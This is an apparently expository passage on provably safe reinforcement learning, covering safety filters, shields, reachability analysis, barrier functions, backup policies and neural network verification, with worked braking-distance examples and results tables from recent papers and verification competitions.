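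Now suppose the car is 20 m from the wall, moving at 13 m/s, and the filter checks ten times per second. The car needs 16.9 m to stop. If the agent proposes to hold its speed, the car will be 18.7 m from the wall at the next check, so the filter allows the action. It allows the same proposal again at 18.7 m, because the car will still have 17.4 m left. Holding speed a third time would leave only 16.1 m, so the filter blocks the action and brakes. The car stops half a metre from the wall.

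The induction fails if the real car brakes more weakly than the modelled one. At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 14.1 m/s needs 25 m to stop. If it starts braking 20 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s, although every action that brought it to that point passed the check. The filter can detect the problem a tenth of a second after braking starts, but by then no action passes the check, because the car is 18.6 m from the wall and would need 18.9 m to stop even with the modelled braking.

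### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Filters differ in what they do with an unsafe proposed action. Suppose a robot can turn up to 10 degrees either way, the filter can verify only turns of up to 4 degrees, and the agent proposes turning 8 degrees right.

- Replacement substitutes another safe action. This can be a random turn of up to 4 degrees or a fixed fallback, such as driving straight on.
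- Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, which is 4 degrees to the right.
- Masking restricts the agent's choice beforehand. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole range so that a full turn becomes 4 degrees, and the proposal becomes 3.2.

Rescaling also changes proposals that were already safe, so a 3-degree turn becomes 1.2 degrees. Masking is simpler when the agent chooses from a short list of separate actions, because the program deletes the unsafe ones and scales up the remaining probabilities so they total 100 percent. If an agent would choose three actions with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent and the first is unsafe, the other two get 60 and 40 percent.

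The method of replacing unsafe actions also affects learning. Projection sends every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries edge actions far more often than others. In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, these actions often led to states with few safe actions left, and a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the agent with almost no choice. Random replacement spreads the agent's experience over all safe actions, but the agent learns from actions its policy did not choose.

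### Computing the safe set

For the car, one formula describes the safe set. Most systems need a computer to find it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One example rule is that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. A program turns the rule into an automaton, which tracks how long the valve has been open and whether anything has broken the rule. The designer also supplies a coarse model of the environment with a finite number of states.

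The program then treats safety as a game in which the environment moves first and the agent replies. It starts with all states that satisfy the rule, then deletes any state where the environment can make a move that leaves the agent no way to stay within the remaining states. It repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form a control-invariant set, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent inside it. A car heading for a cliff therefore has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or correct the agent's choice afterwards.

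As with other hard guarantees, the model has to cover all safety-relevant behaviour. It can leave out the rest, which keeps the game small, but the number of states still grows quickly with the number of variables. If each variable has ten values, six variables give a million states and ten variables give ten billion.

Reachability analysis works with continuous quantities such as speed and position. The Hamilton-Jacobi version places a grid over all states and calculates, at each point, whether the best control can avoid failure under the worst disturbance. It can find safe sets of any shape, but a grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points for four variables and a trillion for six. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables, and Oh and colleagues put it at six. Set-based reachability analysis avoids the grid by calculating a simple geometric shape that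 contains every state an action could lead to. If that shape lies inside the safe set, the action passes. The shape usually also contains states the system could never reach, so the filter may reject safe actions.

A control barrier function replaces the yes-or-no check with a margin $h(x)$, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For a system whose state changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$ under action $u$, Yun and colleagues give the condition as

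$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0 .$$

The first term is the rate at which the margin changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin grows, so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must not shrink once it reaches zero.

For the car, $h$ can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With $\alpha(h)=h$, a car 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a margin of 10 m and may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 12 m/s and the same distance, the margin is 5.6 m, and the car must brake at 2.7 m/s² or more. The earlier filter would have let it hold 12 m/s for another four checks before braking fully. The barrier function gives a smoother ride here, but it intervenes earlier than safety requires. A steeper $\alpha$ would reduce this difference.

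| Method | What it can handle | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Rules about sequences of events, in a model with finitely many states | Exponentially with the number of variables and the length of the rule |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Safe sets of any shape | Exponentially with the number of variables |
| Set-based reachability | Safe sets built from particular shapes | Polynomially with the number of variables, for most shapes |
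| Control barrier functions | Systems that respond linearly to the action | Cheap for each check, but finding $h$ can take exponential time |

### The first comparison of the three approaches

Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning, then tested three filters (replacement, projection and masking) on two simulated tasks. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables. They combined the filters with five learning algorithms and trained each combination with ten seeds. All the filters used the same control-invariant set, so differences in reward between them came from how each one changed the agent's actions.

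No filtered agent violated its constraints during or after training, while the unfiltered agents did so even after their learning had converged. This confirms that the filters worked as designed, but it was not a hard test of the model. The disturbances pushing the drone came from the same bounded set that the filter assumed, and a stronger gust could have broken the guarantee.

On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often. Projection sometimes failed because small rounding errors left the program unable to find any safe action, and needed a fallback. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the drone. Its version for continuous actions represents the safe range as a box centred on the full range, so it loses many safe actions when the actual safe range has a different shape.

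Subtracting a small penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened helped both replacement and projection. With this penalty, the filtered agents earned more on average than the unfiltered ones, possibly because the penalty teaches the agent to propose safe actions itself, so the filter rarely interferes. The ranking of the three approaches is less certain than the safety result because it is based mainly on one task.

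### Do filters make agents too cautious?

The usual criticism of filters is that they improve safety but reduce performance. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that an overly conservative safety function could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever. Other researchers have argued that a filter hinders learning, because the agent cannot explore freely or keeps proposing actions that the filter overrides.

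Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained behind a perfect filter can earn as much as the best safe policy. Their proof treats the filter as part of the environment. A perfect filter changes only unsafe proposals, so the agent can carry out every safe action and no unsafe ones. The most it can earn is therefore the same as in the original problem with unsafe actions forbidden. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one if it still explores enough.

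The theorem covers the end result of training but doesn't address how long training takes, and nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots. For these reasons, Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, with five seeds per method. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed target without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square.

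Both filters used a fallback policy trained to avoid failure. The value-based filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car nearly stopped without a violation. A stationary car is safe in these tasks because nothing else moves. If a later proposal fails the test, the fallback policy can still complete the stop the filter already simulated.

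The rollout-based filter had no violations during training in either task. The value-based filter had some because its network made errors. It still had fewer than CPO or an unconstrained agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. On the Goal task, both filters led to about the same return as the unconstrained agent. On the Circle task, the agent using the rollout-based filter learned faster and earned a clearly higher return than the others, probably because it spent less time driving into walls.

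These results are good evidence that a filter does not have to reduce performance. They do not test the theorem directly, because neither filter was perfect. The tasks also suited the filters, because the obstacles never moved and the simulated car could be predicted very accurately. A filter for a real car would also need an accurate simulator, and stopping might not be safe in traffic.

Researchers are making learned filters more reliable, but a high success rate does not prove that a filter is always safe. In *FAITH* (2026), a method for systems with many state variables, agents trained behind the learned filter had safety rates of 99.98 percent in one environment and 100 percent in another. In the same experiments, agents that had not learned to work with the filter had lower returns and were slightly less safe.

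### A learned backup policy that needs no proof

PS2-RL, by Yun and colleagues, combines learning with a hard guarantee and had no violations in safety tests of 10,000 episodes per task. The method starts from a small base set around a steady state, such as level flight, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the system safe. A backup policy then learns to bring the system into this set from as far away as possible. It scores $\beta^N$ if it arrives safely after $N$ steps, where $\beta$ is slightly below 1, and zero if it fails. With $\beta=0.99$, arriving in 10 steps scores 0.90 and arriving in 50 scores 0.61, so the policy learns to recover quickly.

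The backup policy doesn't need to be proven safe in general, because the filter simulates it from the current state over a fixed period at each decision. The states from which the simulation reaches the base set without violating a constraint form a control-invariant set, since the system can always follow the simulated path and then stay in the base set. A poor backup policy makes this set smaller, but the system can still remain safe from any state in it.

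The filter applies the barrier inequality at points along the simulated recovery, then selects the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the inequality at every one of those points. Such an action always exists because the backup policy's action satisfies the inequality at all of them. The program can also calculate how a change to the proposal would change the selected action, so the agent trains through the filter and learns how the filter will adjust its proposals.

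The vehicle in the lane task has three state variables and the drone has ten. The table shows each method's share of safe episodes and the interquartile mean of its distance from the path the reward encouraged it to follow. Model predictive shielding (MPS) also simulates a backup policy, but it replaces unsafe actions instead of projecting them. CBF-RL filters actions with a control barrier function that the designer has to find beforehand.

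| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: error (m) | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
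| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

CBF-RL was overly cautious. It was safe in every episode but followed the path less accurately than the agent with a high penalty and no filter. On the drone, its barrier condition could use only thrust, not rotation, which ruled out many safe manoeuvres. PS2-RL was just as safe and had less than a third of CBF-RL's error on both tasks.

Some error was unavoidable in the lane task, because the path swung 2.5 m to each side and the vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre. A vehicle that followed the path perfectly inside the lane and drove along the limit elsewhere would have an error of about 0.35 m. PS2-RL's error of 0.53 m is not far above that, so its filter can't have increased the agent's error much on this task.

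The size of the safe set explains much of the improvement. On the drone task, the hand-designed backup policy could recover from 60 percent of the relevant states, and the learned one from 84 percent. Near the ceiling, where the task is most demanding, the figures were 36 and 69 percent. In a separate vehicle test with a longer simulation period, the learned policy's safe set covered 98 percent of the largest possible safe set on the slice that the researchers examined.

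MPS is also a filter backed by a safety argument, but it broke the limit in 2.2 percent of lane episodes, by up to 0.67 m. Yun and colleagues link these violations to the test allowing actions to change only at fixed intervals. A proof that assumes continuous control does not automatically cover a computer that acts in steps. PS2-RL's theorem includes conditions for this case, such as a fast enough control rate.

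Yun and colleagues also removed the filter from trained drone agents, and the share of safe episodes fell to zero. The agents had learned to rely on the filter's corrections, so the safety claim applies only to the policy and filter together. When the researchers instead added the filter to an agent that had trained without it, every episode was safe, but tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent higher. This agrees with the recommendation Oh and colleagues draw from their theorem to train and deploy with the same filter.

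The method required modest computation. Training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 for the drone, and each filtered decision took less than a millisecond. Adding two walls to the drone task almost tripled the number of inequalities but raised the decision time by only about a third. The computation per simulated step grows at most with the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than a grid grows. But ten variables is still few compared with a humanoid robot, and the guarantee holds only if the system's motion is known exactly and free of random disturbances. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware.

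### Filters that allow a small risk

If an action can have random results, a filter that allows only actions certain to be safe may block nearly everything. On a slippery path beside lava, for instance, every step might carry a tiny chance of falling in. Some filters therefore allow actions whose risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such filters, called shields, in a small grid world with this danger. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few violations, which is consistent with thresholds that allow some risk. An agent without a shield continued to have violations throughout training.

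Small risks add up over an episode. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore limits the total risk. The designer chooses a probability $\varepsilon$, and the filter must keep the chance of ever breaking the rule at or below it. Each step $t$ gets a risk allowance $\varepsilon_t$, and these add up to at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and an episode has 100 steps, an equal division allows a risk of 0.0005 per step. This is cautious, because steps that carry no risk leave their allowance unused. A less cautious variant carries the unused part forward.

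RECREG estimates the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and a backup policy controls every later step. The backup policy learns only to avoid violations. An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimated the risk under the agent's own filtered policy. That can block an action because the agent would behave badly afterwards, even if the backup policy could easily have kept it safe. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this made the earlier filter needlessly restrictive.

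RECREG has three modes, which need different knowledge and give different guarantees.

| Mode | What it needs | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true probability of every outcome of every action | From the first training step |
| Model-based | Estimates of those probabilities from experience | With high probability, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
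| Model-free | Direct estimates of risk from experience | After the estimates have converged |

The last two modes also assume that any excessive risk shows up within a known number of steps. This is reasonable for a car, which will soon hit an obstacle if it can no longer stop in time. The amount of experience required is a bigger problem. With 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and a permitted error of 0.01, the bound requires about 100 million visits to each combination of state and action, before multiplying by constants and a logarithmic factor. This includes the dangerous combinations, so the agent may have to act unsafely before the guarantee applies.

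In small simulated environments with ten seeds, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, another filter that is given all the probabilities and divides the permitted risk among possible next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments. In a media-streaming task that required a safety probability of 0.96, RECREG's measured safety probability was 0.951, plus or minus 0.009, while ProbShield's was 0.990, with a lower reward. RECREG therefore used all of the permitted risk, and ProbShield left much of it unused. Whether ProbShield was too cautious depends on whether the designer really accepts a 4 percent failure rate.

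A version for camera images and video games uses a neural network to predict what will happen. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This version earned more reward than the rival methods and had a low violation rate. The proof would apply to this version only if the network's predictions were accurate enough, which the experiments do not establish.

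### The caution that a better algorithm cannot remove

The recent results refute much of the criticism that safety filters are too conservative. Older filters often blocked safe actions because their safe sets were too small, and a better backup policy can recover most of the loss. Conservatism caused by uncertainty about the system is harder to remove, because a filter has to account for every case the designer can't rule out.

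If the car's brakes might deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², its filter has to use 4. The speed limit at 20 m then falls from 14.1 to 12.6 m/s, and a car with good brakes drives more slowly than it needs to. The designer can measure the brakes and narrow the range, but if the new range leaves out the true value, the car can collide again. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the guarantee also requires the sensors to report the state within known error bounds, so someone has to verify the perception system too.

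On a wet road, where the brakes might provide only 2.5 m/s² of deceleration, the speed limit at 20 m is 10 m/s. A filter that can't reliably detect water has to enforce that limit on dry days too.

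## Can a trained neural network policy be proved safe?

Neural network verification examines the policy itself, whereas a safety filter can keep a system safe even if its policy is bad. After training, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network has a stated property for every input in a region, or to find an input that violates it. Testing cannot prove this, because a region of sensor readings contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

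### One decision or a whole trajectory

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish properties of a single decision from properties of everything that follows. In their example, a robot measures distances with a laser scanner and can go forward, left or right. When an obstacle is directly ahead, it must not choose forward, even if its readings are slightly wrong. Let $\mathcal{X}$ contain every reading within the sensor's error range, and let $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the network's scores for forward, left and right. The robot takes the action with the highest score, so the property is

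$$\max(y_1,y_2)>y_0\quad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal{X}.$$

This is a one-step property, so the verifier can check it using only the network and the region $\mathcal{X}$, without a model of the robot or the room. A trajectory property requires that a robot starting anywhere in a given set never collides, so the verifier also needs a model of how the robot moves.

The first kind of property does not imply the second. Take the car from the previous section, which can brake at 5 m/s², and suppose a verifier proves that its policy brakes fully whenever the car is within 5 m of a wall. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop. If it starts braking at 5 m, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s, even though every decision satisfies the property. Conversely, a policy may break a one-step property only in states that the car never reaches, so a counterexample doesn't always mean that an accident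 is possible.

### Searching for a counterexample and bounding the output

Most verifiers use one of two basic methods or a mixture of them. A very small network is enough to show how they work:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that $y$ stays below 1.5.

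An exact search looks for an input with $y\ge 1.5$. Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it returns 0. Once the search fixes which ReLUs are on, the network becomes a linear formula that standard software can solve. If only the first ReLU is on, then $y=x$, and if only the second is on, then $y=-x$. In both cases, $y$ could reach 1.5 only if $x$ were outside the region. If both are on or both are off, $x$ must be 0 and so must $y$. No case gives a counterexample, so the property holds.

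Bound propagation instead calculates a range for each part of the network. With $x$ between −1 and 1, each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. The calculation allows both ReLUs to return 1 at once, which is impossible because they depend on the same $x$.

Splitting the region at 0 solves the problem. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first ReLU returns 0 and the second returns at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. The same bound holds for $x$ between 0 and 1, with the roles of the ReLUs reversed. The two halves cover the whole region, so $y$ is at most 1 everywhere, which proves the property.

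Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$. Applying this line to both ReLUs gives

$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1,$$

because the two $x$ terms cancel. Linear bounds keep track of how the parts of the network depend on the input, which plain ranges do not. The leading verifiers combine them with splitting, a procedure called branch and bound, and often try a quick search for counterexamples first.

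A bound that fails to prove a property does not refute it. If the property were $y<0.9$, the bound of 1 would leave the question open, and the verifier would have to find an input such as $x=1$ to show that the property is false.

### Why the general problem is hard

A network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ on-off combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Branch and bound usually avoids checking most of them, but no known method avoids exponential growth for every network.

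Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard because even a small network can represent a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy them all. If true is 1 and false is 0, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ equals 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. For each variable $x$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is 0 only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. A network that adds up all these terms can therefore output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. NP-hard means that a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 0 could be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and with it every problem in the large class called NP.

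NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and verifiers often do much better on the networks people want to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. The table shows its results on six sets of problems.

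| Problem set | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| 3-SAT puzzles written as networks | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Learned safety certificates | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be difficult | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

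The ACAS Xu networks are the closest of these to the one-step example. Each has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and recommends a turn. When researchers first checked these properties, the checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

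A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The largest classifier in the table has 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The difficult classifiers are much smaller, and Ladner and colleagues' competition included them partly because the leading verifier had failed to solve some of them within 1,000 seconds.

### Following the policy through time

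Closed-loop reachability analysis can prove a trajectory property by repeating the bound calculation at every step. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the actions the network could take there, and uses a model of the system to calculate a set that contains every possible next state. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state up to the chosen time, every trajectory is safe until then.

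The calculated sets can grow even when the real system converges. Suppose a robot's distance from its target line is $x$ and its policy moves it by $u=-x/2$ at each step, so the true distance halves each time. If the verifier treats $x$ and $u$ as independent, a starting range of −1 to 1 allows moves between −0.5 and 0.5, and the next range is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the calculated range reaches almost 58 on each side, while the true distance is below 0.001. The error has the same source as in the ReLU example, but here it multiplies at every step.

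Verifiers reduce this growth by using shapes or formulas that record how states and actions depend on each other, and by splitting the set of starting states. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four such tools on 12 control tasks. The table shows how long three of the tools took to complete a proof.

| Task | Hidden layers of the controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
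|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, standard training | 2 of 64 neurons | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 of 64 neurons | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Four-rotor drone | 3 of 64 neurons | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 neurons | No proof | No result reported | No proof |

In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle for six seconds and end in a goal area. Both controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single states, which made its behaviour much easier to bound. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and only 25 for the robust one. A designer can therefore train a controller so that proving it safe takes less computation.

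The docking controller also came from reinforcement learning. Its speed limit depends on its distance from the other spacecraft, and it must obey the limit for 40 seconds. Simulations look safe, but the set CORA calculates "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting conditions probably contribute, because at the nearest starting point the highest speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. Even a tiny overestimate of the speed there makes a safe controller look unsafe. JuliaReach completed a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which leaves a much larger margin.

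Several other proofs cover less than the original task. In the CartPole task, a controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart and makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA proved that the controller succeeds, but only for a starting range shrunk to 40 percent of its original size in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6 percent of the original region. JuliaReach's proof for the drone shrinks the starting range around zero by a factor of 100 in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of the original region.

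The controllers in these tests are also small. None has more than about a thousand neurons or receives more than 12 inputs. A policy that drives from camera images would be far beyond what these results cover.

### Proving a certificate instead

Some one-step properties imply safety over a whole trajectory. If every step the policy takes from a set of safe states ends in that same set, a trajectory that starts there stays safe, by the same induction that safety filters use. The verifier can then check single steps instead of tracking a growing set of possible states through time.

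Barrier functions, which the previous section described as filters, can define such a set. For many systems nobody can write down a suitable function, so researchers train a second network, $h$, to represent it. With $\pi$ for the policy and $f$ for the model of the system, the verifier has to prove, for every state $s$ with $h(s)\ge 0$, that

$$s \text{ is safe}\quad\text{and}\quad h\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big)\ge 0 .$$

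The policy, the model and $h$ together form one larger network, so an ordinary one-step verifier can check these conditions. The task is also harder than the obstacle example because the conditions must hold over the whole range of states, not just near one sensor reading.

The 12 learned certificates in VNN-COMP come from control tasks with two to six state variables. Three verifiers solved every problem, and six of the 12 certificates were invalid. This is a strong reason to verify learned certificates before relying on them, because a filter built on an invalid one could allow an action that leads to an accident.

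A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it must decrease at every step. In the competition's drone problems, verifiers had to confirm this decrease across different parts of the state space. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and no other tool proved any of them. But a small neural network, trained to approximate the usual equations, modeled the drone's movements. The proofs apply to that approximation, and extending them to the equations would also require a bound on the approximation's error.

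Marzari and colleagues observe that learned certificates replace one verification problem with another. The designer avoids a long reachability calculation but has to find a certificate that is valid everywhere in the set.

### Probabilities and rules about sequences

Many systems have some randomness, such as a wheel that occasionally slips, so it may be impossible to prove that a violation can never happen. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates the probability of a violation. This requires the policy's action in each state and a model with finitely many states and a known probability for each transition.

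Suppose a robot beside an obstacle gets past it with probability 0.90 at each step, stays where it is with probability 0.09 and hits it with probability 0.01. The probability $p$ of ever hitting the obstacle satisfies

$$p=0.01+0.09\,p,$$

so $p$ is about 1.1 percent. A model with a million states gives a million such equations, and a program solves them together. Unlike an estimate from test episodes, the answer has no sampling error, but it is only as accurate as the transition probabilities.

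Model checking can also handle the kinds of rules that designers use to build shields. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy. In temporal logic, the rule is

$$\Box\,(\text{busy}\Rightarrow\neg\,\text{inside}),$$

where $\Box$ means "always". As with a shield, the checker turns the rule into an automaton, then combines it with the model. A rule with a 30-step deadline needs a counter with about 30 values, so a model with a million states becomes one with about 30 million. For a policy that takes continuous inputs, someone also has to divide those inputs into finitely many states.

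### How much of the region is unsafe?

A single counterexample does not show whether a policy fails at one odd input or across a large part of the region. Some methods therefore try to find all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. This is harder than finding one, and doing it exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle.

Approximate methods are much faster than exact ones. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on a collision avoidance network. On the same network, PREMAP, which uses linear bounds, found 90.8 percent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe, which relies partly on random sampling, found 90.5 percent in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent. On a harder task in which one aircraft has to rejoin another, RF-ProVe found 90 percent in 66 seconds, while PREMAP found 79 percent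 in 656 seconds.

These maps are useful for repairing a policy, because a designer can collect more training data in the dangerous areas or add a filter there. But if a map contains only 90 percent of the unsafe inputs, an input outside it may still be unsafe. Methods that calculate an outer boundary avoid this by including every unsafe input, though they also include some safe ones.

Sampling weakens the guarantee further because its results hold only with a stated confidence, as do the bounds from test episodes. The size of an unsafe region also differs from the probability of failure in use. If 0.1 percent of possible readings lead to a collision, a robot whose usual route produces one of them every hour will still crash every hour.

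### What a proof covers

A safety proof applies to one set of network weights. Further training or rounding the weights to fit on a smaller chip changes them, so the policy then needs a new proof. Proving one trained policy safe also doesn't guarantee that the next policy trained with the same method will be safe.

The proved property has to cover what the designer cares about. A proof that a car never leaves its lane does not rule out a collision inside the lane. The set of starting states covered by the proof matters as much, because the proof does not apply to a drone that starts outside that set, even if the drone appears to behave normally.

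Trajectory proofs also depend on the model of the environment. One ARCH-COMP task uses networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For a pilot initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the advice safe over ten steps if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks and starting positions, both tools found a violation when the pilot instead chose the permitted acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together.

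The result of verification can depend even on how often the controller is assumed to update its action. In a pendulum task, three tools proved that a controller works if it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates, and under that assumption the pendulum fails to reach the required range in time. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, but only the one that matches the real controller's timing is useful to its designer.

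Policies with memory are harder to verify because their actions depend on an internal state built up from past observations. The verifier must cover every internal state that can occur, or the proof has a gap, but if it also includes impossible states, it may report counterexamples that could never happen. Marzari and colleagues list verifying these policies as an open problem, along with verifying teams of agents and policies based on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

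### Can the verifier be wrong?

A sound verification algorithm never declares a false property proved, but a bug in its implementation can cause the tool to do so. Researchers usually look for such bugs by comparing tools. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, running the network on that input shows which is right. When no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed.

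Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct answers nearby, so that the usual searches would miss the errors. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, so any claimed proof for one of these cases must be false.

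Three well-known verifiers made such claims. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on three networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each declared all ten cases in two other networks proved when run with one of their splitting methods. Both relied on the same software library, whose code for layers that average neighbouring values was written as if the averaged patches never overlap. When they did overlap, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the mistake after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. The agreement between the two tools was weak evidence because they shared the faulty code.

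One result from the 2026 competition deserves similar caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on a pair of vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN, the next best tool, proved 123. On a set of more conventional image classifiers, ACT proved 35 problems and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The designers of the transformer set had removed most cases with findable counterexamples, and no tool found any in the remaining cases, so a program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score as ACT. Marabou also reported proofs for every problem in this set in 2023, and that result later turned out to be unsound. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition results can't confirm that they are.

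The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. Their published error counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean many false proofs. Agate has the highest count, 955, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them. Invalid counterexamples waste time, but a false proof is more dangerous because it could lead someone to deploy an unsafe policy.

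Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems solved, has no recorded errors in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The lack of recorded errors is encouraging, but the competition can detect an error only when a valid counterexample or a known answer exposes it.

Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the deployed network computes with limited precision. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. A network that adds 100 million to its input and then subtracts it should therefore return 1 for an input of 1, but it returns 0. Real networks rarely contain such an extreme calculation, but small rounding errors can change the result when it is close to the limit.

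Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to satisfy the stated limits exactly. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof.

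A verifier can also allow for rounding in its own calculations by always rounding its bounds outwards. PyRAT's developers claimed this protection in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In the 2026 report, they claimed it only for calculations on ordinary processors, although PyRAT can also use graphics processors for speed.

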